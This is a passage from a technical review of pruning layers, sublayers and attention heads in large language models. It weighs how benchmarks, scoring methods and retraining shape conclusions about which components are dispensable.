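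Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, found direct evidence for this in Llama-2-7B. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the prediction loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Deleting the last layer raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its feed-forward sublayer raised it to 12.35, while deleting only its attention sublayer raised it to 7.65. They suggest that the last feed-forward sublayer works as part of the step that turns the final vector into token scores.

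The rule has an exception, though. Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, removed layers from the top of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B without healing, in one version taking the final layer as well and in another sparing it. With a tenth of its layers gone, the 13B model scored 54.8% on MMLU when the final layer went too, and only 27.1% when it stayed. The intact model scored 55.4%. (The paper's other scores for models that keep the final layer are doubtful. On three of the four tests, the table for removing whole layers and the table for removing only feed-forward sublayers are identical in every row, which looks like a copying error. The MMLU columns do differ.)

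These findings are compatible if the last layer works well only on the kind of vector it received in training. In an intact model, it is essential for predicting text. Removing the layers just before it changes its input, and it may then do more harm than good. Tyukin and colleagues offer the same explanation.

A second experiment by Gromov and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They ignored the distances and deleted the deepest layers of Llama-2-70B, keeping only the last. Without healing, accuracy fell quickly to near chance, even though this model tolerates a well-chosen cut of the same size. With healing, this simpler method did about as well as choosing layers by distance. Keeping the last layer is therefore good advice if the model is healed or the cut is made at earlier layers.

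Gromov and colleagues take the success of the crude method as strong evidence that healing repairs the mismatch at the cut and doesn't teach the model anything new. That success also limits what anyone can infer from a healed model about particular layers. If cutting either of two blocks gives nearly the same result after retraining, a good score doesn't show that the chosen block was the dispensable one.

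### Badly used layers, or knowledge stored elsewhere?

Gromov and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat stretch. Current training methods may make poor use of the deeper layers, or the shallow layers may hold the knowledge that these questions require. Roughly, the deep layers are idle if the first explanation is right, but they could be specialised for something that MMLU doesn't test if the second is.

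Pruned versions of Llama-2-70B were given three more tests to find out what the deep layers might be for. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems that take several steps. In HellaSwag, the model chooses which of four endings best continues a short description. The third test was MMLU again, but with the model writing out its reasoning before it answered. Scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell as soon as any layers were removed, while scores on this version of MMLU stayed flat over a range of removals, as they had on the ordinary version.

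If the deep layers were unused, removing them should not hurt performance on any test, so the GSM8K result is evidence against the simplest version of the first reading. Gromov and colleagues lean towards the view that shallow layers store knowledge and deep layers do more complicated computations, such as mathematical reasoning. They also considered whether pruning hurts whenever a model has to write many tokens before answering, but the third test is evidence against this.

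The evidence for this division of labour is weak. Choosing the most likely ending is close to ordinary text prediction, so HellaSwag scores may have fallen for the same reason that the prediction loss rose, and not because reasoning got worse. On GSM8K, one wrong step usually spoils the answer. If a problem takes five steps and pruning lowers the reliability of each from 99% to 95%, the share of correct answers falls from 95% to 77%. On MMLU, a faulty argument can still lead to the right letter. The written-out version also started from a much lower score, about 43% compared with 69% for the ordinary version, so it had less room to fall. Later experiments have tested more thoroughly how well models reason after pruning.

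The deletions show that a model can answer MMLU questions without a large block of its deeper layers. They don't show which of the remaining layers hold the knowledge it uses, and Gromov and colleagues leave open whether that knowledge is in the shallow layers, in the middle ones or spread out.

### Block Influence and direct damage

The method in *ShortGPT* resembles that of Gromov and colleagues but scores each layer separately. Men and colleagues call the score Block Influence:

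BI(l) = 1 − average over texts and tokens of cos( x(l), x(l+1) ).

If the vectors before and after a layer have a cosine of 0.95, its BI is 0.05. The pruning method computes each layer's BI on a sample of books, averaging over all tokens, not only the last. It then deletes the layers with the lowest scores, which need not be adjacent. *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020) used a similar idea earlier, selecting layers for removal by the cosine between their input and output at a single token that represents the whole sentence.

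BI measures the change at the point where the layer writes to the stream. The damage from removing the layer appears at the model's output, after all later layers have processed the stream, and the two can differ a great deal. Take a vector of length 10 and a layer that adds 0.5 to it at a right angle. The cosine is 0.9988 and BI is about 0.001. If the final step multiplies exactly this direction by 8, the layer supplies 4 points of the lead over the nearest wrong answer, and removing it could flip the answer. A second layer might add 5 in a direction that no later step uses. Its BI is 0.106, about 85 times as high, but removing it does nothing. (The example leaves out normalisation.)

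Men and colleagues tested the score by removing each layer on its own and measuring perplexity. Removing layers with a higher BI generally raised perplexity more, so the score is a useful guide in practice. It also takes less computation than testing each removal directly, which needs a new run for every layer. One run over the sample gives the BI of all layers, and the texts need no labels. But a correlation for single layers doesn't guarantee that BI will pick a good set of ten to remove together, because it describes each layer in the intact model, and removing some layers changes the inputs to others.

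Men and colleagues found that another ranking did nearly as well. It compares the length of a layer's output with the length of the stream after that output is added. Removing the deepest layers first gave good results on MMLU but poor results on perplexity. *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* argues that cosine similarity mainly captures geometry, and instead ranks layers by a measure of the information in the stream. Geometry may account for part of the pattern, because the stream tends to grow longer with depth, and an addition of the same size then changes its direction less.

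Xin Men and colleagues removed nine of 32 layers from Llama-2-7B and ten of 40 from Llama-2-13B, and did not train the models further afterwards. In XSum, the last test in the table, the model summarises news articles.

| Test | 7B, intact | 7B, nine layers fewer | 13B, intact | 13B, ten layers fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.4 | 44.0 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| HellaSwag | 71.3 | 53.0 | 74.8 | 66.6 |
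| XSum | 19.4 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 17.6 |

The smaller model kept almost all of its performance on MMLU but lost almost all of it on XSum. Removing nine layers from a version of the same model with its weights compressed to save memory left its MMLU score at 43% but raised its perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8.

The paper reports that the pruned models kept about 90% of their performance, averaged over 13 such tests, but this figure is somewhat too high. Llama-2-7B scored 33.0% on one test with three possible answers and 50.0% on another with two, about what guessing would give. Scores like these can't fall much, however badly pruning damages the model, so including them raises the share of performance that appears to survive.

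Men and colleagues suspect that errors build up as a model writes, but they say the reasons still need exploring. The later version of *ShortGPT* uses separate pruning methods for multiple-choice tasks and generation. Men and colleagues also tried to repair the 7B model by putting small feed-forward networks where layers had been removed and retraining it, but this raised its XSum score only from 0.7 to 4.9. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* uses a similar repair, training one small network to replace a run of consecutive layers. When such a substitute helps, the removed layers were evidently contributing something, even if a simpler network can replace part of that contribution.

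### Attention sublayers and feed-forward sublayers

Researchers can also remove just one of a layer's two sublayers, attention or MLP. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, compared removing whole layers, attention sublayers and MLP sublayers. They scored each sublayer by 1 minus the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after it, then deleted the lowest-scoring ones in a single step, without retraining. Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers, averaged 73.9% accuracy on eight tests before any removal.

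| Number removed | Whole layers | Feed-forward sublayers | Attention sublayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71.0 | 73.2 | 73.8 |
| 8 | 67.7 | 72.5 | 73.7 |
| 16 | 54.4 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| 32 | 49.3 | 55.7 | 73.8 |
| 40 | – | – | 71.5 |
| 48 | – | – | 66.9 |

Removing 32 of Llama-2-70B's 80 attention sublayers lowered its benchmark score by 0.1 points. Removing half of them lowered it by 2.4 points and made text generation 48% faster. Removing whole attention sublayers also shrinks the key-value cache, even in models whose heads share keys and values. With half the sublayers removed, Llama-2-70B's cache shrank from 20 to 10 gigabytes.

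The journal version of the study, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), reports that the newer Llama-3-70B ran 43.4% faster and scored 1.8 points lower without half of its attention sublayers. It calls the effect of removing feed-forward sublayers catastrophic. Similarly, OPT-66B could lose about 70% of its attention heads but only 10 to 20% of its feed-forward sublayers.

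Some smaller models tolerate fewer removals. When He and colleagues removed eight of the 32 attention sublayers from Llama-3-8B, its average over four tests fell only from 67.6% to 67.4%. Removing 12 lowered the average to 65.8%, and removing 16 lowered it to 55.4% and cut MMLU accuracy from 65.5% to 38.2%. Llama-2-13B held up much better without half of its 40 attention sublayers, with its average over eight tests falling only from 68.2% to 64.9%. How well a model works without half its attention sublayers therefore depends on more than whether it is very large.

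Tyukin and colleagues found the same order with a cruder method, removing sublayers from the top down. Removing attention from the top third of Llama-2-13B's layers lowered the average score on four tests from 58.5% to 56.8%. Removing the feed-forward sublayers instead lowered it to 48.2%, and removing both lowered it to 45.4%.

These averages understate the losses because scores on one of the four tests, TruthfulQA, rose as layers were removed. TruthfulQA measures whether a model avoids popular misconceptions, and the score went from 36.9% to 45.3% when the whole top third of layers was removed. Tyukin and colleagues suggest that shrinking a model can make it more truthful. The score could also rise because a damaged model is less likely to choose the popular answer, even if it is no better at identifying the true one. Without TruthfulQA, the losses are larger, at 3.4 points for attention,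 15.1 for feed-forward sublayers and 20.2 for whole layers, but their order is the same.

On MMLU the order is reversed. Removing the top third of the attention sublayers from Llama-2-7B lowered its MMLU accuracy from 46.6% to 39.4%, while removing the corresponding feed-forward sublayers lowered it only to 43.9%. The 13B model scored 51.3% without the attention sublayers and 53.4% without the feed-forward sublayers. In experiments by He and colleagues, Llama-2-70B with 16 feed-forward sublayers removed scored 69.1% on MMLU, slightly more than the intact model, but its accuracy on BoolQ fell from 83.8% to 53.6%, little better than random guessing. Someone who tested only on MMLU might therefore conclude that feed-forward sublayers are more dispensable than attention sublayers.

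The comparison favours attention in two other ways. Feed-forward sublayers hold most of a model's weights, so removing 16 of them cuts more of the model than removing 16 attention sublayers. The results for whole layers may also be unusually bad. Llama-2-70B scored 29.3% on MMLU after He and colleagues removed 16 layers, while Gromov and colleagues removed more than twice as many from the same model before its score collapsed. Healing can't explain much of that gap, because it had little effect on MMLU. The choice of layers probably does, since He and colleagues picked them one at a time and Gromov and colleagues removed a single block, but the two papers' results aren't enough to be sure.

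Even so, most of the evidence suggests that attention is easier to remove than feed-forward sublayers. When He and colleagues ranked both kinds of sublayer together for Llama-2-13B, the first 18 removed were all attention sublayers. *ElastiFormer* (2024) found that the prediction loss of Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, worsened faster when the model skipped feed-forward sublayers than when it skipped attention heads. The amount of damage differed between mathematics and programming tasks.

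### What easy removal says about attention

Removing 32 attention sublayers at once from Llama-2-70B hardly changed its average score. If each sublayer had been removable only because others in the group could do its work, removing all 32 together would have lowered the score noticeably. This is fairly strong evidence that, on these tests, either the remaining parts can do the work of those sublayers, the tests didn't need that work, or the sublayers' combined contribution was too small to change many answers.

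The model still needs some attention, because a feed-forward sublayer processes each token separately. With no attention at all, the model would have to predict the next token from the current one alone. As He and colleagues removed more attention sublayers from Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, accuracy eventually fell towards chance. Their method mostly removed deep sublayers first. Heads in the shallower layers may already have moved the important information to the last token before the deeper layers run, at least when the prompt is short, so the deeper heads would add little. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support to this idea. It finds that heads which direct much of their attention to the first token are concentrated in deeper layers, and that removing them changes accuracy very little.

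A low score for an attention sublayer is also weak evidence of what it learned in training. He and colleagues report that attention sublayers look redundant even in untrained, randomly initialised models, so part of the explanation must lie in the architecture. They point to attention patterns that concentrate on few tokens, token vectors that are too alike, and attention outputs that are small compared with the residual stream.

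The contrast with feed-forward sublayers could also be partly an artefact. Deleting a sublayer is zero ablation, so some of the damage may be spoofing. This effect would be larger for feed-forward sublayers if they write larger constant vectors than attention sublayers do. Mean ablation would show how much of the difference remains.

The number of layers that can be removed also depends on the prompts. On GSM8K, He and colleagues could remove up to seven attention sublayers from three out of four 7-billion-parameter models without a significant loss of accuracy, although one of the three, the base Llama-2-7B, was already poor at mathematics. The fourth, a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned for mathematics, lost accuracy quickly. The researchers suggest that an ability acquired only through fine-tuning is superficial and easily lost.

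They also tested a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to long texts. The model had to sort banking questions into 77 categories using examples in a prompt of 2,000 to 14,000 tokens, so it had to find the relevant examples far back in the text. Average accuracy was 65.6% with all 32 attention sublayers and 65.4% with two fewer. Removing four lowered it to 61.4%, and removing eight lowered it to 48.0%. Llama-3-8B, which also has 32 layers, could lose eight attention sublayers with almost no drop in performance on short questions. Removing eight feed-forward sublayers from the long-text model instead lowered its accuracy to 39.0%. Each average is based on only 100 test questions per prompt length, but the loss of more than 17 points from removing eight attention sublayers is too large to ignore, and the task depends heavily on moving information between distant tokens.

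## Which abilities are lost that the first tests missed?

Most of the tests that make layers look dispensable do not require a model to write its answer. On MMLU or BoolQ, the testing software supplies the possible answers and takes the one that the model finds most probable:

choice = the answer a with the highest log P(a | question).

This is likelihood scoring. In generation scoring, the model writes a reply token by token, and the software searches the reply for an answer.

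Likelihood scoring is more forgiving than generation scoring because it compares only the probabilities of the answer options. Suppose a damaged model gives 97% of its probability to opening its reply with nonsense, 1.5% to the letter B and 0.5% to each of the other three letters. If B is right, the model scores a point, although under generation scoring it would nearly always write the nonsense. Each token it generates also becomes input for the next, so one early mistake can spoil the rest of the reply.

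### One test, three ways of scoring

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, tested how much the scoring method matters when layers are removed. They removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU in three ways. Two methods compared likelihoods, either of the listed options or of each answer as a continuation of the text. In the third, the model generated text until it reached a final answer.

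Under both kinds of likelihood scoring, removing the earliest layers caused most of the damage. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and deeper layers also caused substantial losses. The questions and the shortened models were the same, so the difference must come from what each test required, which means the deeper layers do contribute to writing answers.

Song and colleagues attribute the extra losses to multi-step reasoning and long-range coherence, but their experiment doesn't establish this. A model that still knows the answer can also fail a test that requires written answers, because it states the answer in an unexpected format or never states it.

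They also tested the models on GSM8K, where the model writes out its working. Removing certain single layers from Qwen3-8B, including layers 6, 23 and 35, caused sharp drops in score, the worst more than 50 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B and a distilled version of it (one trained further on the output of a stronger reasoning model) lost 60 points or more at the worst-affected layers, which were shallow or in the middle, while the deeper layers mattered less. These results don't fully fit the conclusion in the paper's abstract that reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers, since layer 6 of Qwen's 36 is not deep and the Llama results fit even less well. According to the paper, though, Llama was sensitive in its middle and deep layers in another run with eight solved examples in the prompt, so the prompt may matter as well as the model.

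The measured damage was much smaller on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test. Under likelihood scoring, no single removal lowered Llama-3.1-8B's standard accuracy by more than about 6 points. The problems differ from those in GSM8K, so the scoring can't account for the whole gap, but someone who tested mathematical ability only this way would have missed most of the damage.

### Why HellaSwag looks both fragile and robust

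Results on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the likely ending to a passage, seem to conflict. Gromov and colleagues found that scores fell as soon as they cut any block of deep layers from Llama-2-70B. Song and colleagues removed single middle and late layers from Llama-3.1-8B and found almost no change, and sometimes a slight improvement. Only removing early layers lowered scores substantially, by up to 30 points.

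Both results are possible if many deep layers each make a small contribution. An ending is several tokens long, and its score is a sum over all of them:

log P(ending) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + …,

where each probability takes the preceding text into account. Removing one deep layer may then narrow the right ending's lead over its rivals without changing the answer, while removing a whole block reverses it. On a real test the leads vary from question to question, and those with the narrowest leads flip first, so accuracy slides downwards as the block grows. A loss of a point or two from a single layer is also easy to overlook beside a loss of 30.

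Alternatively, the neighbouring layers may be able to make up for one missing layer but not for eight. Accuracy can't distinguish the two explanations, but the size of the lead after removing a single layer could. The models also differ in size and age, which may explain part of the conflict.

### What remains after retraining

A pruned model can still do worse on written tests after further training. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed about a quarter of the layers from four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, then retrained them. The intact model answered about 90,000 prompts, and the pruned model trained on those answers with QLoRA. Llama-3.1-8B kept 63.4% of its average score on written tests, compared with 32.2% when it trained on the answers that came with the same prompts.

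The table shows the share of the intact model's score that remained on each test after the researchers removed layers chosen by Block Influence. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test programming, and XSum tests summarisation.

| Model | Seven multiple-choice tests | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSum | Average of the four written tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3% | 75.8% | 63.4% | 39.0% | 75.4% | 63.4% |
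| Gemma-2-2B | 85.9% | 25.9% | 38.9% | 29.8% | 87.6% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1% | 39.5% | 50.9% | 71.5% | 6.6% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5% | 32.9% | 28.3% | 39.8% | 86.1% | 46.8% |

The contrast is real but somewhat smaller than it appears from these figures. Guessing alone would score about 32% on the seven multiple-choice tests, half the intact Llama's score, but almost nothing on a written test. Llama's multiple-choice average fell from about 64% to 58.8%, so it kept a little over 80% of its margin above guessing, which is still well above 63.4%. Results also varied among the multiple-choice tests. The healed Llama kept 98.4% of its MMLU score but only 82.6% of its HellaSwag score, consistent with the earlier evidence that large cuts lower HellaSwag scores more.

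How well summarisation survives depends on how many layers are removed and which ones. When Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers without healing, XSum scores stayed stable except at layers whose removal made the text break down in general, while mathematics and programming scores dropped sharply at particular layers. With a quarter of the layers removed, three of the four models in the table still summarised fairly well, but Mistral hardly could. Llama kept only 2.9% of its XSum score when the researchers took the layers from the end of the network instead. Summarisation may need less exact work than mathematics, but it does not survive every cut.

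Much smaller cuts do less harm. With only two layers removed, Llama and Qwen kept roughly 85 to 90% of their performance and produced text 10 to 15% faster.

### Wrong sums and unmatched brackets

A low GSM8K score could mean that the pruned model has stopped producing sensible text. Shrestha and colleagues tested this by measuring how often four-token sequences recurred in its replies. Qwen and Llama still produced largely normal text without the layers whose removal most damaged their mathematics and programming. By contrast, Mistral without layer 24 kept rambling after giving a valid answer, so its text became far more repetitive while its scores held up.

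Some of the errors were elementary. In a problem about chickens that lay six eggs a day, a pruned model correctly worked out that there were 32 chickens and set up 32 × 6, but gave the product as 364 instead of 192.

To separate arithmetic from writing, the researchers gave the models 200 problems such as "(7 + 5) − 6" and scored only the first token of the answer, which was always a single digit. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama lowered both its accuracy and the probability it gave to the right digit. The model wrote nothing before the answer, so difficulty with writing long text can't explain the drop. With a quarter of the layers removed, the average accuracy of three models fell to 29%. Healing restored some of the lost accuracy, but Llama still scored about 50%, compared with 60% when intact.

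Shrestha and colleagues treat the remaining gap as a lower bound on the errors to expect in longer problems. That claim is too strong, because a model that writes out its working can compute 7 + 5 first and then subtract 6, while the first-token test requires both steps at once. The intact Llama solves 79.3% of GSM8K problems but only about 60% of these small sums. The test shows that pruning harms arithmetic itself, but not how much of the GSM8K loss comes from that harm.

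Programming is a convenient test because running a program reveals what kind of error it contains. Removing layer 23 from Qwen sharply increased the number of mismatched brackets, such as a square bracket closed with a round one. To avoid this error, the model has to keep track of a bracket that may be many tokens back, which picking one letter on MMLU doesn't require. Healed models still made such mistakes, and more often on MBPP+, where they write a function from a description, than on HumanEval+, which supplies the function's first line.

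Deleting layer 23 causes bracket errors, but this does not show that layer 23 tracks brackets. A later layer may track them and fail because the deletion has given it an unfamiliar input.

### Longer reasoning fails sooner

Newer models often write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and they tend to do better when allowed to write more, an effect called test-time scaling. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, studied how layer removal changes this effect in two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B. They tested the models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, with limits of between 512 and 8,192 tokens of thinking. They cut layers by Block Influence or from the end, and also used LaCo, which merges neighbouring layers.

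Qwen3-8B tolerated the removal of one layer, and its scores still rose with longer thinking. After two or three removals, its scores dropped sharply and extra thinking brought little or no gain. Removing just one layer substantially damaged s1.1-7B. MMLU accuracy meanwhile declined only gradually. On the 30 problems of AIME24, a mathematics competition for school students, Qwen3-8B's score fell to nearly zero once a tenth of its layers were removed. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so small differences on AIME24 mean little, but this drop was large.

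Wang and colleagues gave models several attempts at each problem and measured the probability that at least one of k attempts was right, for k up to 32. More attempts helped the pruned Qwen3-8B on AIME24, but they didn't close the gap to the intact model when two or more layers were missing.

The pruned models often got stuck in loops. The researchers counted a reply as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens at least ten times. In the intact Qwen3-8B, 10% of replies looped. Removing one layer by Block Influence raised the share to 40%, and removing two raised it to 100%. Looping can't fully explain why longer thinking stopped helping, because this also happened with LaCo, where the loop share of Qwen3-8B never rose above the intact model's 10%. With one layer removed, penalising repeated tokens lowered accuracy on AIME24 from 47.8% without a penalty to 12.2% with the strongest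 one.

Fine-tuning stopped the loops but did not fix the mathematics. On one AIME problem, s1.1-7B with a layer missing kept repeating a single line about the number 17. After fine-tuning, it produced an orderly argument but settled on the wrong prime number and answered 5 instead of 110. The fine-tuned models had recovered much of the form of the reasoning. They checked their work and revised earlier steps about as often as the intact model, and in some cases more often, although they broke problems into fewer subgoals.

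Wang and colleagues also removed each layer in turn and found that almost all of them mattered for long reasoning. This is good evidence that few layers are idle, but weaker evidence that the layers specialise in reasoning. In a solution thousands of tokens long, even a tiny increase in the chance of an error at each token can make most answers wrong. A small general loss of precision could therefore look like the loss of a reasoning ability.

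### Heads that find text in the prompt

Single attention heads can pass short tests in the same misleading way. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy information out of a long prompt. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long unrelated text, asked a question about it, and watched each head while the model wrote its answer. A head counted as copying a token if the model was writing a token from the needle and the head's highest attention weight lay on that same token in the needle. The score is the share of the needle that the head copied:

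retrieval score = (needle tokens copied by the head) / (all needle tokens).

A head that copied nine tokens of a ten-token needle would score 0.9. Over about 600 trials per model, only 3 to 6% of heads averaged above 0.1, the threshold for counting as a retrieval head.

Masking about 50 of the highest-scoring heads, roughly 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100. Masking the same number of other heads did far less harm. Retrieval failed gradually as more heads were masked. With only the strongest retrieval heads masked, a model might still answer that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich, but leave out the park named in the needle. The weaker heads could therefore retrieve part of the needle but not all of it. With more heads masked, the answer was still fluent but recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

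Wu and colleagues then tested Mistral-7B on MMLU, GSM8K and MuSiQue (a set of questions that require several facts). Masking retrieval heads made little difference when the model gave only its answer. When the prompt had it write out its reasoning first, masking them seriously hurt its performance, and the model overlooked important information in the question. A test that asks only for answers can therefore make these heads look dispensable. Part of the contrast may come from low starting scores, because models that answer mathematics problems without any working get many of them wrong anyway, so their scores have less room to fall. Low starting scores can't explain the needle test results, though.

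Later tests suggest why removing components one at a time doesn't reveal these heads. Song and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a task of looking up one entry in a list of pairs, and the model remained nearly perfect after the removal of any single layer beyond the first few. In the older Llama-1-7B, layers 8 and 10 mattered, but removing any single head in layer 8 lowered the score by no more than about 5 points. These results would be expected if several heads in different layers can retrieve the same entry. Removing one of the first few layers lowered the score by up to 80 points, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that retrieval happens there. However, removing the very first layers harms most abilities, so the drop is weak evidence about retrieval in particular.

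The retrieval score counts only literal copying. A head that finds the right passage and helps the model paraphrase it would score zero, so more heads may be involved in retrieval than the score shows. The score is still in use, for example in *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which aims to improve long-context models through retrieval heads.

### Two measures of learning from examples

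Researchers have also drawn different conclusions about which heads let a model learn from examples in its prompt, because they used different tests. The main candidates were induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. The other candidates are function-vector heads, which seem to carry a compact summary of a task when the prompt gives several examples of it, such as words paired with their opposites.

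To find them, researchers shuffle the answers in the prompt, so that the examples no longer show the task, and then set one head's output to its average from correct prompts. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer y:

score = P(y | shuffled prompt, head output restored) − P(y | shuffled prompt).

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. The two scores are still correlated, and a typical function-vector head scores higher on induction than 90 to 95% of all heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran a second set of removals in which they removed heads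 of one kind but kept the top heads of the other.

On tasks with ten examples in the prompt, removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy markedly, even when the best induction heads were kept. Removing induction heads while keeping the best function-vector heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, at least in models with more than a billion parameters. But in models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more for token-loss difference, which is the prediction loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th.

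Much of the early case for induction heads relied on this second measure, but *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that removing most other heads raises it. Suppose an intact model has a loss of 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. If a removal raises the losses to 3.8 and 3.1, the difference grows to 0.7. The model has become worse at both tokens, but its score improves because it now has more to gain from context.

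These results cast doubt on Crosbie and Shutova's finding that induction heads are essential for learning from examples, because Crosbie and Shutova did not set aside heads that also act as function-vector heads. But the results don't refute the finding for Llama-3-8B or InternLM2-20B, the two models in which removing 1 to 3% of heads did so much damage, because neither was among the 12 tested. Crosbie and Shutova also used tasks with arbitrary labels such as "Foo" and "Bar", which the model can only learn from the prompt and where copying may help more. In InternLM2, blocking only the induction pattern did even more damage than removing the heads, though a head with both functions might depend on that pattern too.

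Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same split in the most recent comparison, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They trained three models of about 3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens: an ordinary transformer, one that began with four layers and grew by duplicating blocks of layers, and one that passed its input twice through the same block of eight layers. In all three, removing function-vector heads did more harm to few-shot tasks, and removing induction heads did more harm to the token-loss difference. When the researchers removed larger shares of heads, the grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary one did.

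Kapl and colleagues also removed 9% of heads and measured the loss at each position in texts 4,096 tokens long. Removing function-vector heads did roughly constant harm beyond the first tokens. The harm from removing induction heads grew with position, and in the grown and looped models it eventually became the larger of the two. Subtracting the loss at one position from the loss at another cancels out a constant harm, so the token-loss difference can make important heads look unimportant. Short test texts understate the importance of induction heads, because they end before those heads matter most.

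### A reasoning head in the last layer?

Removing a single head had the most dramatic effect in Qwen3-8B. Song and colleagues removed the 32 heads of layer 35 one at a time and had the model write solutions to GSM8K problems. Most removals made little or no difference, but certain heads each lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points when removed. They call these "reasoning heads".

Layer 35 is the last layer (counting from 0), so the output of its heads passes only through that layer's feed-forward sublayer before the model calculates the logits. Later tokens can't attend to this output, because layer 35 computes its keys and values from the residual stream before the heads add to it. A head in this layer can therefore affect the rest of the solution only through the choice of the next token, and it can't hold an intermediate result for later steps unless the model writes that result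 down.

The removed component might still do something indispensable. It could copy a number from an earlier line of the working, which is part of solving the problem, or it could just keep to the expected format or end the solution at the right point. Failing at any of these would be enough to ruin a GSM8K score. The drop could also come from spoofing, in which the removal gives later layers misleading input.

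Some indirect evidence suggests that layer 35 of Qwen3-8B helps shape the output. The model's MMLU accuracy under likelihood scoring depends mainly on its earliest layers, so removing layer 35 mostly leaves the ranking of given answers intact. But this evidence is weak because MMLU doesn't test mathematical reasoning. The pattern also varies between models. In Llama-2-7B, Men and colleagues removed all the heads of the last layer at once with hardly any effect on perplexity. In the distilled Llama, the most damaging removal of a single head in layer 30 lowered the score by 0.8 points, or about ten problems on the full GSM8K test of 1,319. With 32 heads in the layer, one removal may well produce a drop that large by chance.

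None of the published tests separates reasoning from shaping the output. An experimenter could have the intact model write the solutions, feed them token by token to the model without the head, and see which tokens become less probable. If these were mainly the numbers, the head would be helping to calculate or copy them. If they were mainly the closing phrase or the end marker, it would be a formatting head. Replacing the head's output with its mean would test for spoofing.

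When a head's removal did damage, removing any one of the heads that share its keys and values caused similar losses. If these heads could substitute for one another, removing just one would have been harmless, so such substitution is unlikely, whatever the heads do.

### Would better healing restore what is lost?

These experiments may have healed the models too briefly or on the wrong material. To test this, Shrestha and colleagues trained pruned models on the task itself. They had the intact models generate eight solutions to every problem in the GSM8K training set, then trained all the weights of the pruned models on about 54,000 of these solutions.

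| Model | Intact | Pruned, before training | Pruned, best after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | – | 11.3% |

The recovery from almost nothing to more than half suggests that much of the initial collapse comes from a mismatch that training can repair. The remaining gap is less conclusive. Llama reached 60.1% on the same test after QLoRA training on general prompts, which takes less compute, about 9 points more than after full training on GSM8K. Mistral also did better with the general prompts. Full training on GSM8K was meant to give the pruned models their best chance, but these results show that it didn't, so its scores can't be the most the models can recover.

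Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and learns from whether its answers are right, brought further gains. Qwen kept 41.8% of its intact GSM8K score, up from 32.9%, and Mistral reached 28.5% accuracy, about 61% of its intact score. Mistral's accuracy fell sharply when training continued past 1,500 steps. In Wang and colleagues' long-reasoning experiments, fine-tuning on 10,000 examples worked better than on 1,000, but models missing two or three layers still performed far below the intact model, and the gap grew with longer reasoning.

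These efforts are all small compared with the training that produced the models. The retraining was much larger for Minitron, a released model made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and then training the rest on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. After further healing by Shrestha and colleagues, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half its unpruned baseline's score, and 15.3% on MBPP+, about a third of the baseline's score. The intact model scored 58% on the first-token arithmetic test. The researchers report that this fell to 13% after pruning, little better than guessing among ten digits, and did not recover after the additional training.

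Minitron lost twice as large a share of its layers as the other pruned models, and those layers were selected by a different method, so Shrestha and colleagues treat it only as suggestive evidence. Its developers report stronger results after several more stages of training, including on mathematics and code, but the released version had not gone through those stages. Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that recovery is impossible, and Wang and colleagues allow that large-scale retraining might succeed. The evidence therefore covers only retraining on a modest scale, which restores multiple-choice scores much more readily than written mathematics and programming.

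A complete recovery would not prove that the removed layers had done nothing. A lasting loss could mean that the removed layers held something the others can't learn, or just that a network with fewer layers can carry out fewer steps before producing a token. Training a model of the reduced depth from scratch on the same data would help distinguish these explanations. If it did no better than the healed model, the reduced depth would be the more likely cause.

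## Are the removable parts idle?

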